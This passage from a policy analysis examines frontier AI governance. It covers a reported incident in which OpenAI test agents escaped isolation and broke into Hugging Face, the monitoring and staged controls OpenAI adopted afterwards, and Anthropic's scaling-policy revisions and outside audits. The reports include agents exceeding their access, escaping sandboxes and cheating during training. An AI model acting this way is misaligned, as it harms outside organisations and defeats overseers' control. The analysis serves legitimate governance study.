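| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. It repairs the affected service and resumes testing. |
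| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

The managers who handled the outage did not know about the messages the team had seen in May. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, lists isolated test environments with restricted outgoing connections among the company's security measures. An agent had got round such restrictions two days before the framework was published.

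OpenAI had also been monitoring some models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. In August, it admitted that this monitoring had focused on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and had not covered all training and inference with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model.

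Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers attribute the incident to human error in setting up the test environment. That is compatible with OpenAI's account of misaligned behaviour, because stronger isolation might have contained the model, but a better-behaved model would not have pushed so hard against the environment's limits.

Other developers have reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta has disclosed an incident during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

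### Which rules applied

For Internal Model 1, the answer is mostly "none" or "perhaps":

| Rule | Did it apply? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not, since the model was never on the market. |
| SB 53, internal risk | Probably, if the model was above the compute threshold and a test counts as internal use. |
| SB 53, incident reports | Doubtful. Most categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. Another covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. |
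| Preparedness Framework, High level | The duty to add safeguards before release never arose. The duty before large-scale internal use depends on whether testing counts. |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical level | No. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at this level. |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Perhaps, as one of the unspecified internal cases. |

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents played a smaller part in the incident, copying some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Because GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model, the European Commission could more easily argue that OpenAI had to report what they did. The Commission might then have received a report on GPT-5.6 Sol but none on the model that did most of the damage.

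A reporting duty alone would have made little difference to the attack. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it made the connection. Reports of the warning signs in May and June would have been more useful, but nobody outside OpenAI had suffered serious harm yet, so the duty might not have covered them.

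General law can still apply after the harm. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on a compute threshold or a release date. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state wants better monitoring, secure test environments and $2,500 for each violation, Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*.

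These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. If the state wins, developers will have a strong reason to take care in testing, though they may have to infer from the judgment what care requires. Criminal law fits less well, because computer-crime offences usually require that a person intended the intrusion. Hugging Face could have claimed damages, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power for work on defences.

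### Pauses and staged reviews

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI then checked each kind of work before resuming it. The two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.

The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An intrusion could therefore last about an hour before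 anyone stopped it, compared with several days in July.

On 20 September a research model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. A week after the incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls a full safety case an aspiration for now.

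In November, OpenAI set out different safeguards for each stage of a model's life:

- **Research:** the model works in isolated environments without live internet access.
- **Internal deployment:** staff can give the model access to the internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI therefore tests the model's alignment first and watches its behaviour closely.
- **External deployment:** OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers and against misalignment on a much larger scale.

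OpenAI's monitoring automatically stops the work if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A separate control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The stages address the main weakness of the High threshold, because OpenAI no longer waits until a model is Critical or close to release to require precautions. But they are one company's rules, and OpenAI can change them.

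### Would an earlier threshold have helped?

The simplest reform would be to require safeguards at the High level during development as well as before release. OpenAI has supplied some evidence that this would have worked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes a company statement that, judging by retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. But OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers, and outsiders would need the same models and records to check the claim.

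Even if the claim is true, turning those safeguards on would have made the test safer but less informative. OpenAI had left out the filters that block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the most the models could do. With the filters on, a low score would have been only weak evidence that the models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities.

A capability threshold during development also has a timing problem. The developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how to contain it, but finding out means letting it try. OpenAI was running this kind of test when the agents broke out. To avoid this problem, a developer could treat any new model as at least as dangerous as the most capable existing model of similar size until tests show otherwise. Internal Model 1 would then have started with the precautions suitable for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though OpenAI underestimated Internal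 Model 1.

Developers could also use a measure that does not require the model to act. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, have proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that they would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can calculate it during training without giving the model any tools. However, Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It might therefore miss much of what reinforcement learning adds, and OpenAI's agents learned to cheat during that kind of training.

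No threshold would have helped much with the alert of 27 June. OpenAI already had a warning and the power to stop the test, but its staff decided to continue. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a bill, introduced in Congress in July, that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. That ability is necessary, but in June OpenAI lacked a rule on when to use it. The new rule requires staff to pause the work unless they can show that the alarm is false. It would probably have stopped the agents two weeks before they reached Hugging Face, provided that somebody classed the alert as serious enough.

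Linch's *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* proposes outside auditors for all internal deployments, mandatory logs for untested models and mandatory reports of large incidents. Logs and audits would have made someone more likely to connect the messages seen in May with the outage in July. They would also apply from the first day of training, whatever anyone believed about the model's abilities.

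In the September incident, a model reached the internet even though OpenAI had already strengthened its isolation and monitoring. The model's access was limited, and OpenAI stopped the run. One case cannot prove that the new controls limited the escape, but it is consistent with the view that pre-release rules are better at limiting escapes than at preventing all of them.

### The cost to research

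The running cost of monitoring is the easiest cost to estimate. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20% of the compute monitored, so a developer that spends $50 million on monitored inference would spend about another $10 million on monitoring. That figure excludes the engineering work and the delays, which OpenAI says have been large. Some of the paused work was safety research, so the company moved that to the new environments first.

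False alarms add to the delays. Suppose a developer monitors 20,000 agent runs a day and wrongly raises a top-level alarm for one run in 10,000, which makes two false alarms a day. If half of these take more than 30 minutes to clear, staff will pause work unnecessarily about once a day. This hardly matters if they can stop a single run, but stopping a whole cluster would be very expensive.

A pause also helps competitors. OpenAI says its halt in September hurt its competitive position and that it did not know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A legal duty would spread the disadvantage more evenly among the leading companies it covered.

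The same duty could be unworkable for a university. A research group with one rented server cannot keep safety, security and research staff on call around the clock, and its models are rarely capable of a serious attack. A compute threshold would exempt nearly all such groups, although a few might work with powerful open-weight models trained by others.

The choice of trigger also affects safety research. If duties began only when a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, the developer could avoid them by testing less, and would then know less about the model it was training. A duty that began with any large training run, or whenever a capable model received tools and permission to run code, would not give the developer that reason to test less.

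## Who sets and checks the thresholds

Wherever a duty begins, somebody has to choose its trigger and decide whether a model has reached it. This involves four separate powers:

- Writing a threshold means choosing the ability or number that calls for stronger safeguards.
- Judging it means deciding whether a particular model has reached it.
- Changing it means replacing the wording or the number later.
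- Punishing a breach means making a developer pay for ignoring the rule.

| Power | Company policy (Anthropic's) | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | State laws (California and New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board's approval | Lawmakers wrote the compute threshold. Each signatory of the Code writes its own risk tiers. | Lawmakers wrote the compute and revenue thresholds. Each large developer writes its own capability thresholds. |
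| Judging | The same two officers | The provider, though the Commission can designate or evaluate a model itself | The developer |
| Changing | The same two officers propose, and the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. | The Commission for compute, and the signatory for its tiers | The developer, for its own thresholds. California requires it to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. |
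| Punishing | Nobody outside the company | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

A company that holds all four powers can follow its policy without ever having to stop. If a threshold becomes inconvenient, the company can judge that its model falls below it, rewrite the threshold or excuse the breach. The state laws prevent only the company from excusing a breach.

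Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that it is legally unclear in California what would count as a developer violating its own framework. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a promise to "consider" a pause is almost impossible to break. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically breach Californian law.

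For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $1.5 billion.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

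Anthropic replaced this promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced the division between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but protection against theft by the most capable states, which earlier versions had required for more dangerous models, became a recommendation.

The rewrite also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but warned that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached it. The company kept only a higher threshold for AI research. It also added a category for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and some of its models already fall into this category.

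Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the result is bad for everyone. The public faces the combined risk from all developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would determine the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

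Some invented figures show what the argument depends on. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to:

1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

The pause makes people safer unless it also raises the risk from each of the other four to about 2.5%. The argument therefore depends on how much a careful developer at the frontier makes its rivals safer, for example through research they copy or laws it helps to pass, and nobody has measured this.

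Williams and Freund give the change a qualified defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They wrote it for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but speak only for themselves. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use an exception in the policy to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate the risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't keep.

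They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a fault in the old policy. But the new policy reduces the temptation largely by attaching lighter consequences to the admission, so it also constrains the company less.

The critics Williams and Freund say that many people had understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them, so some now doubt its new promises as well. They also fear that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments because it would have cost the company a lot of money. A report that admits the risk is too high and then defends the release would probably have much less effect. Other companies that modelled their policies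 on Anthropic's may also weaken them without adopting its new reports.

Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. This seems right, although campaigning for a law doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

Critics can also point to the original purpose of these policies. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, says the first goal was to make developers work on safety urgently, because a company that could not train its next model without better safeguards would hurry to build them. To create that urgency, Anthropic now relies partly on a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it can revise and does not treat as firm commitments.

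In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of these goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how data retention could improve its safeguards. Goals like these are easy to confirm, but meeting them does not show how much safer the models have become.

### Adjusting to rivals

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception considerably, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also have had to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

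Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, which weakens the charge that it abandoned an unconditional promise in 2026. The company now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same. OpenAI's policy still works the older way, since the company can reduce its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

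Anthropic has made two promises that can require it to delay its models, one for when it has a clear lead and one for when every close competitor has strong safeguards. Neither applies if, for example, three companies are level and one of them is careless, which is probably more common than either of those situations.

Another Anthropic promise could apply. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, the company promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

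Comparisons with rivals can also let the total risk grow. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against competitors' could weaken standards together. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each argues that its model adds only 5% to the existing risk. The total rises to:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The risk is now 63% higher, though no developer added much. Anthropic has a safeguard against the reasoning that a developer can go ahead because it adds little risk. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the company's Risk Report, and the report must explain how rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own.

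### A revised threshold and a close decision

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying that this would "better track the threat model of concern". Two days later, it called the change a clarification in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. On 9 June, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the revised threshold, but described this as "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

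These dates do not show why Anthropic changed the threshold, but its effect is easier to examine:

| | Before 26 May | From 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | It significantly helps people make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. | It takes the place of scarce expertise, so that a team can complete the whole process from design to deployment. |
| Whom it helps | For example, a team with moderate resources and expert support | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and people with recent PhDs |
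| Comparison | None stated | Without the model, the team would need one of a few hundred or so leading specialists. |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to pass and considers it another weakening of the policy. He objects that it treats a shortage of top experts as the only obstacle that matters. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that the revision raises the threshold.

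"Strictly" is too strong, because the new wording covers less destructive weapons. A model that could replace a leading specialist in making a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would meet the new threshold and not the old one. But a model that halved the time an expert team needed, without replacing any of its members, might meet only the old one.

Mythos 5 may be closer to this second kind of model. Anthropic thinks the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. That sounds very much like significant help, so under the old wording the decision might have depended on how destructive the weapons could be. Anthropic had said in May that its arguments about earlier models would work under either wording, but that does not settle the question for Mythos 5, which is more capable.

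Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have crossed the threshold came from a harmless exercise in protecting crops from an engineered fungus. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. All six pairs had access to Mythos 5, and three included a specialist in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three pairs without a specialist had beaten all three pairs with one. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

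With only six pairs, this could easily be luck. If every ranking were equally likely, the chance that the top two would both lack a specialist would be:

(3 ÷ 6) × (2 ÷ 5) = 20%

There was also strong evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold. It rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to plan catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had critical gaps. But Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so it did not know which would work.

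Although the model fell below the threshold, Anthropic still restricted its biological abilities. It gave the public a version called Claude Fable 5, with new filters on advanced biology, and let only vetted users access the biological abilities of Mythos 5. The decision that the model fell below the threshold mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that developers protect models above the threshold against even well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5, it kept its existing security and admitted that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biological abilities without safeguards.

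Even if Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's own recommendation would not have bound the company, but its next Risk Report would have had to discuss whether it met the higher standard. Anthropic later judged, again with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold.

To check the decision on Mythos 5, an outsider would need at least:

- the drafts of the new threshold and the comments on them, with dates, and the date of the first relevant Mythos 5 results;
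- a judgement of the same evidence under both wordings, by experts who did not know Anthropic's conclusion;
- full transcripts, scoring guides and results, and access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse;
- a record, written before testing, of which results would have meant that the model had crossed the threshold.

The last item would be the hardest to supply. Anthropic sets benchmarks for notable results on several tests, but exceeding one does not by itself put a model over the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, raises another difficulty, that the judgement depends heavily on exercises with human experts. Outsiders cannot easily repeat those exercises.

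The revision also affected Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave that model only automated tests for biological and chemical dangers, because the more capable Mythos Preview had already been found to be below the threshold. But that finding used the old wording, so *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions whether skipping new human trials was right. Anthropic would reply that its earlier arguments also hold under the new wording, but an outsider would want to see Anthropic apply them to that wording.

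### Grading the policies

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published the most detailed rating of developers' policies in December 2025. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process each carry a quarter of the weight.

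Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision for every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could raise their scores a great deal by copying one another.

The companies did worst at looking for new categories of risk, and none had a clear process for it. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a stated limit on acceptable risk, an outsider can check whether a company followed its threshold but has little basis for judging whether the threshold was low enough.

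The study also reports that an early draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. Again, the order of events does not establish a motive, but it shows why a rating needs to compare each new version of a policy with the last.

Stelling and colleagues graded only what the policies contain, not how well the procedures work or whether the companies follow them, so the scores don't measure how safe the companies are. A careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless one with a long policy. The scoring also involved judgement, although several researchers checked it and published their reasons. Other ratings rank the companies differently. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers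 more than the policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, which came third. Anthropic's scores are out of date too, because they are for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

### Checks from outside

A good policy is of limited use if nobody checks that the company follows it. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance. Most of what the public knows about compliance therefore comes from the developers themselves.

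Companies sometimes report their own failures. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. It considered the risk minimal, and in the next version of its policy it doubled the time allowed between assessments. The longer interval may well have led to better tests, but Anthropic extended its own deadline after missing it.

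Outsiders have much less information. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* alleges that the company failed to publish a required analysis for Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model posed significant extra risks. The public cannot easily tell whether Anthropic missed this deadline, because the 30 days start when the company makes that decision internally.

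Anthropic now promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. This review covers its main procedures, not whether its judgements about risk were right. A separate review of its Risk Reports goes further, because the reviewers comment publicly on the company's reasoning and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But the policy requires this second review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached that threshold.

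Some employees can also act as a check. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to show the full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and a version with minimal redactions to other staff with regular clearance. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to see the full reports. Anthropic says its growth and the sensitivity of some information justify the change. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, including to people other than the officer responsible for the policy.

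The European Commission has the broadest powers of any outside body. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. These powers let the Commission ask whether a company's risk tiers are adequate, as well as whether the company followed them. It has sent requests to more than 30 companies, though a request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law.

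Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Two California bills deal with who does such work. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow conflict-of-interest rules. SB 813, as introduced, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then gain some protection in court. These bodies would apply their own standards, so a developer could not pass simply by following a weak policy it had written. However, developers might seek out the most lenient body if they could choose which one certified them.

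The other recent efforts are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but President Trump described it as a way for firms to "self-police", according to the Associated Press. Earlier that month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

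These checks differ in whether they examine the choice of threshold or only compliance with it:

| Check | Choice of threshold | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes | Yes |
| California's and New York's attorneys general | Mostly no | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | Probably not, if auditors take the developer's own framework as the standard | Yes |
| SB 813, as introduced | Yes, through the certifying body's standards | Yes |
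| AB 1405, as introduced | No | Only indirectly, by regulating auditors |
| White House accord | Not clearly | Yes, but with no legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on their terms | Probably |
| Anthropic's annual review | No | Yes, for procedures |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Partly, if reviewers question the reasoning behind it | Partly |

Embedded evaluators could be especially useful when a company changes a threshold. An evaluator working inside Anthropic in May 2026 might have seen both the drafts of the new wording and the early results for Mythos 5. But evaluators could help the public only if they were free to publish their findings and the company could not dismiss them for doing so.
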